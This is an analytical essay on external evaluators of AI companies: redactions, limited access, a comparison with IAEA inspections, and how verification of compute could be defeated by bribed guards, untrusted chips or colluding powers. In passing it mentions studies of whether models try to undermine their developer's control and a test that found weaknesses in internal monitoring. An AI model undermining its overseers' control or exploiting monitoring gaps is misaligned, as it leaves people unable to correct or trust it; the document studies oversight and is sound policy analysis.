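Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also says that Anthropic does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute, is commercially sensitive. Anyone checking concentration would need that information.

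Redaction can still hide a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could speed up other developers. That may be a good safety reason, but the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

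In its November assessment, METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that important evidence was missing and list what it could and could not discuss. The participating companies had more control over the evidence in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where they first approved which non-public facts could appear. But readers of the November assessment still have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence meant, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

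OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may explain publicly what limits it worked under.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff work with a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public version cannot include results about internal-only models.

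That last restriction matters a great deal for concentration because it covers the models that a few people might have exclusive access to. The board committee would learn what Transluce found, but the public, Congress and rival companies would not.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not fulfil that promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

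The table compares two of these arrangements with IAEA inspections.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | IAEA inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Not Anthropic, if METR meets its rule against financial dependence | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | The agency's member states |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | The inspected state, which has treaty duties but can reject individual inspectors |
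| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only results | The agency, which keeps most technical details confidential |
| What can the checkers do if they object? | Say publicly that redactions affected their findings | Do the same, and appeal to executives and the board committee | Report to a board of 35 countries, which can go to the UN Security Council |

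Access is the weakest point for both company evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

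Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's work since then suggests that it can be frank. On 22 October METR reported that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had revealed several new weaknesses, and in November it disclosed how much of its evidence Anthropic had removed. But frank reports do not resolve the objection about authority. METR once denied, in the undated post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

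An evaluator's work is difficult to check when only one team has seen the evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. A repeatable test would let a second team check the first team's work for mistakes. Repeatable tests help less with judgements about confidential documents, unless the company lets the second team read them too.

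Regular reporting would make it harder to hide a change in access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer, and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions.

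All of this work focuses on whether AI systems are safe and under the company's control. GovAI's three priorities are AI agent monitoring, the agents' security permissions and model alignment. An evaluator could find all three satisfactory while a chief executive used an obedient model for private ends. Evaluators with employee-like access might discover such a project by chance, but if it were secret, most employees would not know about it either.

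### Where the checking could stop

One proposal is to end the chain of verifiers with physics that both sides can observe, such as how the gateway's glass splits light. But guards, who can be bribed, still have to keep other signals from leaving the building. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch each other.

Each side also needs at least one processor of its own to compute and compare the hashes. Cankaya treats any chip made outside the relying country as untrusted. By that standard, only countries with their own chip factories could check anything independently. Simple checking devices can be made without the most advanced factories, but many countries have no chip factories and would have to rely on a larger power's equipment.

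Rivalry is a second possible stopping point. China has good reason to look for flaws in an American processor, and the United States has good reason to look for flaws in a Chinese one. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for when this is enough to deter secret cheating:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If cheating is worth 10 and the chance of being caught is 20%, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it. Rival inspectors make detection more likely, and sanctions increase the penalty. Neither helps much against a leader who expects to be beyond punishment after winning.

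Public scrutiny could serve as a backup when the official checkers fail. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the factory's oversight procedures, paying outsiders who find weaknesses, and giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. They argue that secrecy would protect little because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway. Public scrutiny works for designs and procedures but less well for facts that companies redact, and it always requires someone with the power to act on what the public learns.

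Rivalry and publicity work as safeguards only if the checkers do not collude. Aarne and Petrie state this assumption for countries outside the two blocs, which could trust paired processors only if they trusted the blocs not to work together. The assumption may be reasonable in a safety treaty between enemies, but it is less safe when the aim is to limit concentration, because the two leading powers might both gain from keeping everyone else behind. They could agree to let extra chips through on both sides while their processors kept producing matching results.
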